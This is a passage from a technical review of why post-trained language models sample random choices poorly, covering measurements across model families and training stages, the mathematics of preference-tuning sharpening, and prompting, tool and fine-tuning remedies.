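At 70B, all three Tulu versions were closer to uniform than the base model, largely because they avoided repeating numbers within a list. The most common number of repeats in a list of ten was zero for every post-trained model, but three for the base models and for a true random generator. Such a generator would produce ten different numbers out of eleven in only about one of every 650 lists. Avoiding repeats lowers the total variation (TV) distance from uniform, because a list of ten different numbers omits only one of the eleven. Its TV is 0.09, while a truly random list of ten averages 0.39.

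Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and its base model to choose uniformly among ten digits, and the same task produced a similar gap in OLMo 3. The TVs in the table are calculated from the token probabilities they report, which they measured with reasoning switched off.

| Model | Largest share, base | TV, base | Largest share, post-trained | TV, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.5% | 0.12 | 66.2% | 0.77 |
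| OLMo 3 7B | 13.6% | 0.11 | 69.4% | 0.65 |

The post-trained Qwen model gave a second digit a probability of 31%, leaving less than 3% for the other eight. Its choice among ten digits had an entropy of about 1.1 bits, hardly more than a coin flip, compared with 3.3 bits for a uniform choice. Answers sampled with reasoning on were also far from uniform.

### Targets with unequal probabilities

A uniform target cannot show whether a model follows instructions about probabilities, because a model that spreads its answers evenly for any reason will score well. Jang and colleagues included unequal targets when they compared base and post-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They drew 200 answers for each of five targets: a uniform choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin and the three in the table. Each pair of TVs lists the base model first. The last two columns give the TVs of two simple strategies,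 ignoring sampling noise.

| Target | Llama 3.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2.5 | Equal shares | Always a likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 30% | 0.15 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.30 | 0.08 / 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 40%, 10%, 0%, 10%, 40% | 0.33 / 0.35 | 0.37 / 0.73 | 0.30 / 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 50%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.30 / 0.45 | 0.32 / 0.49 | 0.36 / 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Mean of all five | 0.19 / 0.34 | 0.20 / 0.45 | 0.20 / 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.54 |

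The post-trained model had the higher mean error in all three families, and a second run with a different random seed gave the same ordering. Qwen's post-trained version scored exactly what a model would score by always giving an answer with the highest probability. Mistral's did worse than that on the second target, which is possible only if it often gave answers that should have been rare. The one clear exception was Llama's post-trained version on the 70/30 choice, where it was almost perfect and beat its base model.

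The base models were poor samplers too. Each missed both five-option targets by at least 0.30. Their mean TV was about 0.20, which is what a sampler would score over 200 draws if it ignored the stated percentages and gave every option an equal share. Without sampling noise, that sampler would score 0.18. The base models did better than equal shares on the 70/30 choice and slightly better on the second target, so the percentages had some effect. But most of their advantage over the post-trained models could come from spreading their answers more evenly. This fits the coin experiments by Gupta and colleagues, in which stating a bias did little to change the base models' probabilities.

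Post-training can improve lists of answers even when it makes single answers worse. When Jang and colleagues asked the two Llama models for lists of 20 answers, the mean TV was 0.08 for the base model and 0.06 for the post-trained one. The post-trained 70B Tulu models also wrote better-balanced lists than their base model but gave worse single answers. Better instruction-following may help a model plan a list without helping it make a single draw.

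### Where in post-training the error appears

Mistral's mean TV rose from 0.20 to 0.45 after post-training, even though its developer describes the model as having only supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning from human feedback. This is evidence that the fault has causes other than the commonly suspected one, preference tuning, in which a model learns from judgements of which of two responses is better.

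The developers of OLMo 2, an open model, published it at every stage of training, so Jang and colleagues could follow the error through the process. The mean TV on the same five targets was

- 0.236 for the base model,
- 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning,
- 0.411 after preference tuning with DPO,
- 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

The first two stages added about the same amount, 0.085 and 0.090, and the last added 0.031. Each stage started from the result of the one before, so these figures do not measure the separate effect of each method. Preference tuning might do more or less damage to a model that had not already had supervised fine-tuning. The order of the stages may also matter more in some model families than in others. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites Karouzos, Tan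 and Aletras (2026), who found that some model families lost most of their diversity during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO.

Further training does not have to damage sampling. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model as Qwen's assistant and was trained on trillions more tokens that were not instruction data. Its mean TV was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the assistant, so the number of training steps alone cannot explain the collapse.

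The prompts in these comparisons differed, which weakens the comparisons. Jang and colleagues showed each base model three example questions with answers, but gave the assistants only the request, in their usual chat format. Their last experiment removed this difference by giving every model the same prompt with three examples. They made these models by subtracting the base model's weights from the post-trained model's weights, multiplying the result by a factor α, and adding it back to the base. Setting α = 0 gives the base model, α = 1 gives the released post-trained model, and α = 1.25 exaggerates the change.

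| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning: mean TV | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, full post-training: mean TV | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The error grew with the size of the change in the weights, apart from a tiny dip at the start for OLMo 2. This is the best evidence that post-training itself causes the problem. For Qwen, the prompt format also contributes. The released assistant scored 0.459 with the example prompt and 0.540 with its chat format, so the format accounts for nearly a quarter of the original gap between the two Qwen models. For OLMo 2 after supervised fine-tuning, the two formats gave almost the same result.

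The experiment also suggests that a model can sample poorly even when its average concentration is about right. Averaged over the five targets, a perfect sampler would give its most likely answer a probability of 0.46. The fine-tuned OLMo 2 gave its most likely answer 0.48, yet its TV was 0.317. It may have been too concentrated on some targets and too flat on others, or it may have given too much probability to the wrong answers. Qwen's assistant was plainly too concentrated, giving its most likely answer 0.85.

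### How preference tuning enlarges a small preference

There is a mathematical reason to expect preference tuning to concentrate a model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns a score r for each response from their choices. The usual assumption is that the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ is

1/(1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(y′)])).

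If a share p of raters prefers y, the difference in reward is therefore ln[p/(1 − p)]. Training then looks for the distribution π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the model before preference tuning. The second term is a penalty for moving away from that model, and β sets its strength. To find the maximum, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first part does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. For two possible answers, the odds become

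π*(y)/π*(y′) = [π₀(y)/π₀(y′)] × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β).

Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, 60% of raters prefer the first, and β is 0.1. Raising the preference odds of 1.5 to the tenth power gives odds of 57.7, so the tuned model gives the first answer 98.3% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the same result, with the optimum written as π(y) ∝ π₀(y) p^(1/β). Dividing this by the same expression for the other answer gives the odds above. DPO skips the separate reward model but has the same optimum.

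Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table gives the final share of the preferred answer when the model starts with equal odds.

| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

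This sharpening is useful when a question has one right answer. If 60% of raters recognise a correct solution and 40% make a mistake, the developer wants the model to give the correct solution every time. Sharpening is harmful when the 60% and the 40% have different tastes, and the training data look the same in both cases.

The derivation applies to coin flips only if raters prefer heads to tails or the reverse. If they are split exactly 50–50, the odds stay the same as in the earlier model. Nobody in these studies asked raters to compare "heads" with "tails", or 42 with 17, so the size of any such preference is unknown, but even a small one could have a large effect. With β = 0.01, if raters were evenly split but the reward model estimated that 51% preferred heads, the trained model would answer heads 98% of the time.

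Slocum and colleagues tested their account on chat, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In one example, a model tuned with DPO wrote two-sentence stories about a doctor and kept giving the doctor the same name. These results show that preference tuning reduces variety, but the researchers did not test random choices. For random choices, the best evidence that preference tuning is part of the cause is that OLMo 2's error rose during its DPO stage.

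### Why the penalty does not preserve variety

The KL penalty is meant to keep the tuned model close to the earlier one, but it does not always preserve variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every answer that had one before, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can be too small to matter in practice. In the example with a 60% preference and β = 0.01, the less popular answer keeps a probability of about one in 400 million billion.

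GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling is Designed to Mode Collapse*. According to Skobelev and colleagues, the paper shows that common choices of reward and penalty have an optimum that is itself concentrated on one or a few answers, whichever direction of the KL divergence is used. Better optimisation would then bring the model closer to collapse. The formula for π* shows how this can happen with the usual penalty. A reward difference of Δ between two answers multiplies their odds by exp(Δ/β), so when β is small, even minor differences outweigh the variety in the earlier model. If two answers have equal rewards, their odds do not change, and an answer that was rare before stays rare.

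Slocum and colleagues go further and name the penalty as the cause of lost diversity. That is somewhat misleading, since removing it would leave an objective that is highest when the model always gives the answer with the highest reward. Their more useful observation is that one setting controls two things. The penalty can be split as

−KL(π‖π₀) = H(π) + Σ π(y) ln π₀(y),

where H is the entropy of the tuned model (here in natural logarithms) and the other term rewards answers that the earlier model found likely. Raising β encourages variety, but it also ties the model more closely to its earlier behaviour, which is often what the developer wanted to change. Separating the two terms is one of the proposed training remedies.

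Another argument puts the blame on the learning process. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse training that simply maximises the average reward. In their simplified model, the logarithm of the odds between answers i and j changes at the rate

p(i)a(i) − p(j)a(j),

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a model answers "heads" 50% of the time, "tails" 30% and something unusable 20%, and that either valid answer earns 1 point. The average reward is 0.8, so a is 0.2 for both heads and tails. The rate is then 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04 in favour of heads, although heads earns no more than tails. The answer that is already more common gets the larger boost.

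Sinha and colleagues claim that this leads to collapse even when all rewards are equal. Their claim is too strong for their own model, because if every possible answer earned the same reward, a would be zero for all of them and the odds would not change. The effect occurs only if some answers earn less, as unusable ones would in practice. A KL penalty counteracts it by pulling the odds back towards those of the earlier model. In their simplest experiment, which resembles a random choice, an agent moved on a grid with four equally rewarded regions. When trained with a standard algorithm, it ended up mostly in one region, even with an added bonus for entropy. This experiment did not involve language, and their others concerned sets of hypotheses and molecules. The effect could have contributed to the last rise in OLMo 2's error, which came from reinforcement learning, but nobody has tested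 that.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

The derivation does not specify which answers raters prefer. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that people systematically favour familiar, typical text, a tendency they call typicality bias. As Skobelev and colleagues describe the finding, raters tended to choose the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability, even when the responses were matched for correctness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) emphasises that the bias is therefore in the preference data. Even a reward model that learned the raters' preferences perfectly would reproduce it. The paper's remedy, verbalized sampling, is to prompt the model for several responses together with their probabilities.

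The formula for π* shows what such a bias would do. If raters' rewards include a bonus of a × ln π₀(y) for typical text, and the answers are otherwise equally good, the optimum is proportional to

π₀(y)^(1 + a/β).

With a and β both at 0.1, every probability is squared and rescaled. A number that the earlier model gave twice as often as another would then appear four times as often. Halving the temperature has the same effect, but here the change is built into the model.

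Typicality bias could explain why the post-trained Llama models answered 7 so often, since 7 was already their base models' most common answer. It does not fit the OLMo 3 probabilities as well. Sharpening by raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, but the base model gave 4 a slightly higher probability than 3 (13.6% against 13.2%), while the post-trained model gave 3 about 69% and 4 only 4%. Post-training must have done something other than sharpen the base model's probabilities, unless a difference in prompts caused the change. West and Potts's temperature test also suggests this. If post-training had only sharpened the probabilities, a higher temperature should have restored something close to the base model's answers, but it produced invalid ones.

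The direct evidence for typicality bias comes from open-ended writing. In a small, related experiment, West and Potts compared poems by the 70B base model and two of its post-trained versions. Raters judged pairs of four-line poems on four topics for originality, pleasantness and general preference. The base model's poem was rated the most original on every topic but never the most pleasant. Preference correlated with pleasantness at 0.34 and with originality at −0.08, so training on such preferences would plausibly make poems more conventional. These results don't show whether raters also find 42 a more satisfying random number than 58.

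### Learning from one answer per question

Preference data cannot explain the loss in Mistral or in the first stage of OLMo 2's post-training, because both used supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example responses instead of comparisons. A typical example consists of a request x and one response y, and training minimises −ln π(y|x). If each request appears with only one response, this quantity is lowest when the model gives that response a probability of 1, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* A data set containing "Flip a coin" once, with the response "Heads", would therefore teach the model to say heads every time.

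Base training and fine-tuning use the same loss but different data. Web text contains many continuations of similar passages, while fine-tuning sets often contain a single approved answer to each request.

Few fine-tuning examples are likely to involve coin flips, so the effect would have to spread from other requests. Dierking and colleagues have evidence that one-sided training can spread this way. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on questions about everyday decisions, where one option reflected, for example, individualism and the other collectivism. The training answers always took the same side. Early in the first pass through the data, the models chose that side on nearly all held-out test questions. The result was similarly strong on questions about work and family, two topics left out of training.

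After post-training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to, usually because they could no longer identify which option matched that side. DPO and RLHF had similar effects, and for a given number of training steps, the models lost more of this ability when the penalty for diverging from the base model was weaker. This could matter when models simulate survey respondents, because they must give views that the assistant does not express by default.

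The experiment does not fully explain why models simulate coin flips badly. Its training data consistently favoured one side of a question, and the models extended that preference to similar questions. Ordinary fine-tuning data do not obviously share a bias towards heads or 7. They may instead teach models a more general habit of settling on one best answer, which would match GPT-4o always choosing the likelier option in a 70/30 draw. Jang and colleagues' comparison of training stages shows that supervised fine-tuning makes random choices worse, but they acknowledge that it does not isolate the component responsible, so it does not establish that single-answer examples are the reason.

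### Models with too much variety

Skobelev and colleagues challenge the idea that fine-tuning must reduce variety. They measure variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers are the same:

C(p) = Σ p(x)².

A fair coin has a collision probability (C) of 0.5. The ratio R is the model's C divided by the target's. It is above 1 if the model repeats itself too often and below 1 if its answers are too varied (over-dispersed). A 70/30 target has a C of 0.58, so a model that always gives the likelier answer has an R of 1/0.58, or 1.72, and a model that gives both answers equally often has an R of 0.5/0.58, or 0.86.

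To see why R can go either way, let b(x) be a model's average error in the probability of x over many training runs. The expected collision probability is then

C(p) + variance between runs + Σ b(x)² + 2 Σ p(x)b(x).

The variance and the squared error can only increase repetition. The last term is negative when the model gives too little probability to common answers, and it can outweigh the other two. In the 70/30 example, a model that always gives equal shares has errors of −0.2 and +0.2. The squared errors add 0.08 and the last term subtracts 0.16, so repetition falls from 0.58 to 0.50.

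Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four assistants from the Gemma and Qwen families on real answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the assistants had a median R between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was much closer to 1. After roughly 3,000 examples, R stayed within 10% of 1 for all four assistants on every survey. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore restore variety if the examples contain the variety of real answers. But a small number of examples can also reduce variety. Early in training, Qwen3.5-2B's R rose to 2.2 on an American survey before it fell again.

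These surveys are close to a random-choice task, but the clearest cases of excessive variety come from other tasks. Before any further training, the same four assistants wrote Python programs, and both Qwen models produced more varied programs than human programmers did, while both Gemma models produced less varied ones. The ratio of model variety to human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. The human programs had all passed the tests for their problem, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the apparent variety may come from incorrect programs. The other case was a small model trained from scratch on an artificial language, which was too varied only when it had very little training data. With more data, it too repeated itself more often than the target.

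The ratio also does not measure which answers a model gives. A model that reversed a 70/30 target would have a perfect R of 1 but a TV of 0.40. All four assistants had already been post-trained when the experiments began, so the over-varied programs do not show whether post-training made the Qwen models more or less varied.

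## Getting random answers through prompts and tools

Users cannot undo an assistant's post-training, but they can change the prompt or connect the model to other software. These methods differ mainly in where the randomness comes from. Some rely on the model's own token sampling, while others supply a random number from outside and have the model only calculate the answer from it.

### Ten prompts for the same targets

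Jang and colleagues compared ten prompts on GPT-4o, using the five targets from their study of base and post-trained models. In eight prompts, they asked for one draw per call, making 200 separate calls per target. In another, they asked for lists of 20 draws. In the last, they asked for the distribution itself, then used ordinary software to make 200 draws from it. The table gives the mean TV over all five targets and the TV for three of them.

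| Prompt | Mean of five | Fair coin | 70%, 30% | 40%, 10%, 0%, 10%, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.524 | 0.475 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| Report of the model's earlier answers | 0.472 | 0.305 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| Apology for unclear instructions | 0.476 | 0.295 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| Same report, in the third person | 0.498 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| Warning about mode collapse | 0.517 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.780 |
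| Twenty example draws | 0.499 | 0.485 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| Silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.426 | 0.110 | 0.300 | 0.520 |
| Written-out sampling algorithm | 0.477 | 0.435 | 0.300 | 0.460 |
| List of 20 draws | 0.029 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Stated distribution, drawn by software | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.025 |

On the 70/30 target, seven of the eight single-draw prompts scored 0.300, the same as a model that always gives the more likely option. The prompt that warned about mode collapse did better there, but it made the model overcorrect on the last target. It scored 0.78 on that target, worse than the 0.60 for always giving an answer with the highest probability. Giving the model twenty example draws hardly helped, although examples strongly shifted the probabilities of the smaller models in Gupta and colleagues' coin experiments.

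The written-out algorithm failed in different ways on two targets. The prompt asked the model to add up the probabilities in order, pick a number u between 0 and 1, and choose the option whose range contained u. For the 70/30 target, any u below 0.7 gives the likelier option. The model followed this rule correctly in all 200 calls, but its values of u ran only from 0.23 to 0.65, so it always chose the likelier option. On a target with shares of 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the model chose the option that matched its u in only 20% of calls.

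The last two prompts gave almost perfect results. A perfect sampler would average a TV of about 0.04 on these targets over 200 draws, so sampling noise can explain all of the error in the stated distributions. The model only had to copy those distributions from the prompt.

The lists were just as accurate, and on five other models their TV never exceeded 0.05. Each list has a nearly fixed order, but software could make a fair draw by picking one entry at random.

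### Stating the probabilities and drawing outside the model

Verbalized sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed as a remedy for typicality bias, also relies on stated probabilities. The model writes several possible answers with a probability for each, and software can then draw one of them, supplying all the randomness. If the model writes "heads 70%, tails 30%" and the software draws 0.82 from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the answer is tails because 0.82 is above 0.7.

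One call is enough for any number of draws from the same distribution, which makes the method efficient for simulated surveys. In those surveys, stated distributions were also more accurate than pooled single answers. An agent whose situation changes at every step needs a new distribution, and therefore a new call, for each decision.

The draws can be no better than the stated probabilities, which can be badly wrong. Arabi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to list five outcomes with their probabilities for each of 100 targets. Most of the lists were unusable. With Zhang and colleagues' original prompt, the lists for 46 targets contained only zero probabilities, and those for 14 more named only impossible outcomes. In the best-performing version of the test, the lists that software could read had a median TV of 0.71 from the target. Even with ten lists pooled per target,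 the excess TV was only 12% lower than for ordinary single draws.

Model size may explain much of the difference from GPT-4o's near-perfect result. Zhang and colleagues tested commercial models and open models with at least 70 billion parameters, and reported larger gains for larger models. Arabi and colleagues therefore limit their finding to models of 1.5 billion parameters.

The small model also had a much harder task. Its prompts described processes such as rolling several dice and keeping the highest number, so it had to calculate the probabilities instead of copying them. For three four-sided dice, the probability that the highest number is x is

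(x/4)³ − ((x − 1)/4)³,

which gives 1.6%, 10.9%, 29.7% and 57.8% for the numbers 1 to 4. The same model could usually name a distribution and its parameters, but that test used more familiar types, such as a biased coin. It does not show that the model understood the targets on which it wrote such poor probabilities.

The format can add error too. If a target has 20 equally likely outcomes, a list that gives five of them 20% each has a TV of 0.75, however good the model's knowledge is. Neither study separates the effect of model size from that of task difficulty, which would require testing a large model on the dice targets or the small one on a 70/30 choice. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model came close to Jang and colleagues' targets with lists of 20, so a model does not have to be very large to do this when the prompt supplies the percentages.

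### Accepting or rejecting a proposed flip

*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) adapts a classical method called rejection sampling. In its version, verbalized rejection sampling, the model receives a proposed coin flip and a description of the target distribution, then accepts or rejects the flip. It receives new proposals until it accepts one.

Let q(x) be the probability of proposing x, p(x) its target probability, and M the largest value of p(x)/q(x). The correct probability of accepting x is

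p(x) / (M q(x)).

Suppose the target is 70% heads and software generates the proposals by flipping a fair coin. M is then 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. The model should accept every head and accept a tail with probability 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5), or 43%. On average, 100 proposals include 50 heads, all of which the model accepts, and 50 tails, of which it accepts about 21. Heads make up 50 of the 71 accepted flips, or 70%.

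Now suppose the model accepts too many tails, 60% of them. It then accepts 50 heads and 30 tails, so the share of heads is 62.5%. An error of 17 percentage points in the acceptance rate causes an error of 7.5 points in the share of heads. Because the proposals are fair, the final share of heads must lie between 50% and 100% as long as the model accepts every head, whereas a model that makes the flip itself can also give tails every time.

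Some biases cancel out. If the model accepts both heads and tails half as often as it should, their ratio stays at 70 to 30. A bias toward the word "heads" also matters less when the model outputs a decision to accept or reject.

Xiao and colleagues report that the method reduces the bias of coin flips, but the model still has to make random choices. A model that rejected every tail would return heads 100% of the time, the same error GPT-4o made when asked directly. One that accepted every proposal would return 50% heads. Accepting everything is correct for a fair coin, so a good result there would show only that the proposals were fair.

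The number of calls depends on the target. With fair proposals, a 70/30 coin takes 1.4 calls per accepted flip on average, and a 90/10 coin takes 1.8. Targets with many options can take far more. If one number from 1 to 100 should come up half the time and the proposals are uniform, M is 50, so each accepted draw takes 50 calls on average.

### Putting a random number in the prompt

A single call is enough to get a random answer if the prompt includes a random number and the model only has to convert it into an answer. Gu and colleagues tested this by starting each request with a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

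In one example, a model had to choose among red, green, blue, yellow, purple, pink and black, and the prompt gave 0.639 as the random number. The model divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, a procedure called bucketing. Since 0.639 × 7 is about 4.47, the number falls in the fifth part, so the answer is the fifth color, purple.

For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the models used the inverse of the cumulative distribution function. This function, written Φ for the standard Gaussian, gives the probability of a value at or below a given point, so its inverse turns a probability back into a value:

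x = μ + σ Φ⁻¹(u).

With u = 0.025, Φ⁻¹(u) is about −1.96. For a Gaussian with mean −23 and standard deviation 1, the draw is therefore −24.96.

The table shows the p-values for Qwen3 models of different sizes. Values above 0.05 are compatible with correct sampling.

| Parameters (billions) | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from 0 to 9 | 0.00 | 0.0002 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
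| Standard Gaussian | below 10⁻²³¹ | below 10⁻¹⁸⁵ | below 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

The larger models probably all turned the same supplied numbers into the same digits, as they should if they calculated correctly, because their four values are all 0.23. The Gaussian requires harder arithmetic and a larger model. Without a supplied number, even the 32-billion-parameter model failed both tests by a very wide margin, so it has trouble producing a random number rather than using one.

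The model must use tokens on the calculation for every draw. If the distribution is known in advance, software can do the conversion faster and without mistakes. The method is more useful when the model has to work out the probabilities first, for example when an agent calculates how often to inspect each server and then picks one. It would then be safer to supply the number only after the model has written down the ranges, so that the number cannot influence them.

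Random text in the prompt does not help if the model never uses it in the calculation. Arabi and colleagues put a string of 16 random characters at the start of each prompt for their small model. The median excess TV was 0.546 with a new string each time and 0.542 with the same string in every call, so changing the string did not help. They tested only part of the original method, which also adds such strings during training.

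Randomly changing a prompt's wording varies the answers more than randomly changing its spacing and punctuation. Jang and colleagues asked four open models five open-ended survey questions, such as the respondent's occupation or main news source. Choosing one of ten paraphrases at random for each call raised the entropy of the answers by an average of 1.4 bits, while the spacing and punctuation changes raised it by about 0.01 bits. Paraphrasing is therefore an easy way to get more varied answers, but these questions had no target distribution, so the result does not show that it makes the answers more accurate.

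### Generators and code tools

Computers usually produce random numbers with a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a starting value, called the seed, into a sequence of numbers that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Gu and colleagues gave models a seed and the code for such a generator, and had them work through the code in writing, without running it.

For uniform digits, Qwen3-1.7B reached the generator's correct output 21% of the time, Qwen3-4B 93%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%. The models struggled with Gaussian numbers, which require two outputs from the generator, because they made mistakes multiplying the very large numbers involved by the second output.

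The calculation adds no randomness, so each call needs a different seed. Gu and colleagues suggest using the call number plus a constant. When the models generated their own seeds, they produced some values more often than others and the bias returned. Since somebody has to supply the seed anyway, it is simpler to supply a random number directly, which also leaves less arithmetic to get wrong.

A model that can run code doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself. Gu and colleagues gave Gemini models a Python environment and told them they could use it for sampling. The models wrote sensible code that called a standard random-number function, but separate calls kept producing the same results, probably because the environment started every session with the same seed and kept nothing between sessions. A developer couldn't find this problem by reading the model's code and would have to compare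 the results of many calls.

The draws became reliable when the prompt also told the model to seed the generator, for example with the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro did so consistently, but Gemini 2.5 models sometimes skipped this step. Calls made at almost the same moment could still favour certain numbers. A time-based seed is also a poor choice against an opponent, who may be able to guess roughly when the call was made and reproduce the draw.

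Gu and colleagues propose giving the model a sampler that keeps its state between calls, so that each request continues one random sequence instead of starting a new one. This would also take less computation than having the model write and run a new program for each draw.

### A random string as the seed

In String Seed of Thought, a prompting method by Misaki and Akiba (2026), the model supplies the randomness itself. It writes a random string and then computes its choice from the characters. The prompt does not specify which calculation to use.

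One possible calculation uses the numerical codes that computers assign to characters. Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B and the model writes "k7Qz". The codes of these characters are 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. Dividing 365 by 10 leaves a remainder of 5. If remainders 0 to 6 mean A and 7 to 9 mean B, the model chooses A.

This can work even though a direct answer would be badly biased, because the string combines many small random draws. If the model has a favourite character at each of 16 positions and writes it 90% of the time, independently at each position, it would write all 16 favourites in only about 19% of its strings (0.9¹⁶).

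Adding up the codes also reduces the bias of individual characters. For example, a model could simulate a fair coin by checking whether the sum is odd or even. If each code is odd 60% of the time, the error is 10 percentage points with one character, 2 points with two independent characters, and 0.08 points with four. Misaki and Akiba prove more generally that the total variation distance falls exponentially with the length of the string. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, a later paper by Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), reports that Misaki and Akiba also found that reasoning models came close to the accuracy of a pseudorandom generator on choices among separate options.

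The method needs no tool and only one call, but the model must write the string and do the arithmetic each time. It also depends on the decoding settings, because at a temperature of 0 the model would write essentially the same string in every call and make the same choice.

Repeated strings are a problem at higher temperatures too. Guo and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B often began its strings with the same eight characters, "K7mP9xQ2". How much this matters depends on how the model turns the string into an answer. If it adds up all 16 character codes, eight varied characters at the end may provide enough randomness. If it reads the string as the digits of a number between 0 and 1, the repeated characters largely determine the result. Users who let the model choose the calculation cannot know in advance which it will use.

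### Comparing two strings

Guo and colleagues tested the strings themselves by asking six models for 1,000 random 16-character strings. Of the 95 characters available, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 94, Claude Opus 4.6 used 68 and Kimi K2.5 used only 29, and no model used the characters evenly. The researchers designed their method, dual-seed comparison, to cancel such preferences.

The model writes two strings, shuffles the characters of each, and compares the strings position by position. It records a 1 where the first string's character has the higher code and a 0 otherwise. It then reads these digits as a binary number and scales it to lie between 0 and 1.

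Suppose the shuffled four-character strings are "k7Qz" and "R9mB". Their character codes are 107, 55, 81 and 122 for the first, and 82, 57, 109 and 66 for the second. Comparing the codes in order gives 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 9 in binary. Dividing by 2⁴ gives u = 0.5625. This value selects the more likely option in a 70/30 choice, and gives about 0.16 for a standard Gaussian. Guo and colleagues used strings of 16 characters, which allow 65,536 different values of u.

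The comparison works because a preference shared by both strings favours neither. If two characters are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the higher one, however uneven that distribution is. Ties count as 0, so

P(1) = (1 − c)/2,

where c is the probability of a tie. A model that used 29 characters equally often would have a c of 1/29 and would produce a 1 in 48.3% of comparisons. Uneven use of the characters makes ties more frequent. Skipping tied positions would remove this bias, although the model would then need longer strings.

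A more serious weakness is that the two strings may not be independent. The model writes the second string after the first, so it may avoid repeating characters or follow some other pattern. The first comparison alone determines whether u is above or below one half. If the first string usually started with K and the second with R, u would usually be below one half. Shuffling is meant to prevent this, but the model also does the shuffling and may do it predictably.

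Guo and colleagues tested dual-seed comparison against String Seed of Thought and direct requests, using five models and five continuous distributions. It had the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the target in 24 of the 25 cases. This is good evidence that the method is better for continuous distributions, but not for choices among a few options, the task for which Misaki and Akiba designed String Seed of Thought. Doing better than two other methods also does not mean that its draws would pass a test of correct sampling.

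For each draw, the model must write and shuffle two strings, make 16 comparisons and convert the result, all in one call. Every step is visible, so a user can check the arithmetic but not whether the strings were random.

Guo and colleagues object to external generators because a model that depends on one has not learned to sample. That is a fair point about the model's abilities, but not a reason for users to avoid a generator that works. String-based methods are most useful where the model cannot call a tool and nobody can add a random number to its prompt.

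## Training models to sample correctly

Training can change a model's own probabilities, which prompts and tools leave as they are. Fine-tuning on one approved answer per request teaches a model to repeat that answer, so fine-tuning on answers that vary in the right proportions should teach it to vary its answers in the same way.

### Uniform numbers and baby names

Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, tried this on three assistants, Gemma 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. (Yiming Zhang, the lead author, is not the Zhang who proposed verbalized sampling.) For a request whose valid answers y have target probabilities p(y), they minimised

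−Σ p(y) log π(y),

where π(y) is the model's probability of the whole answer. This is the cross-entropy from base training, with chosen probabilities in place of the frequencies in web text. For a uniform number from 1 to 10, each of the ten answers has a weight of 0.1.

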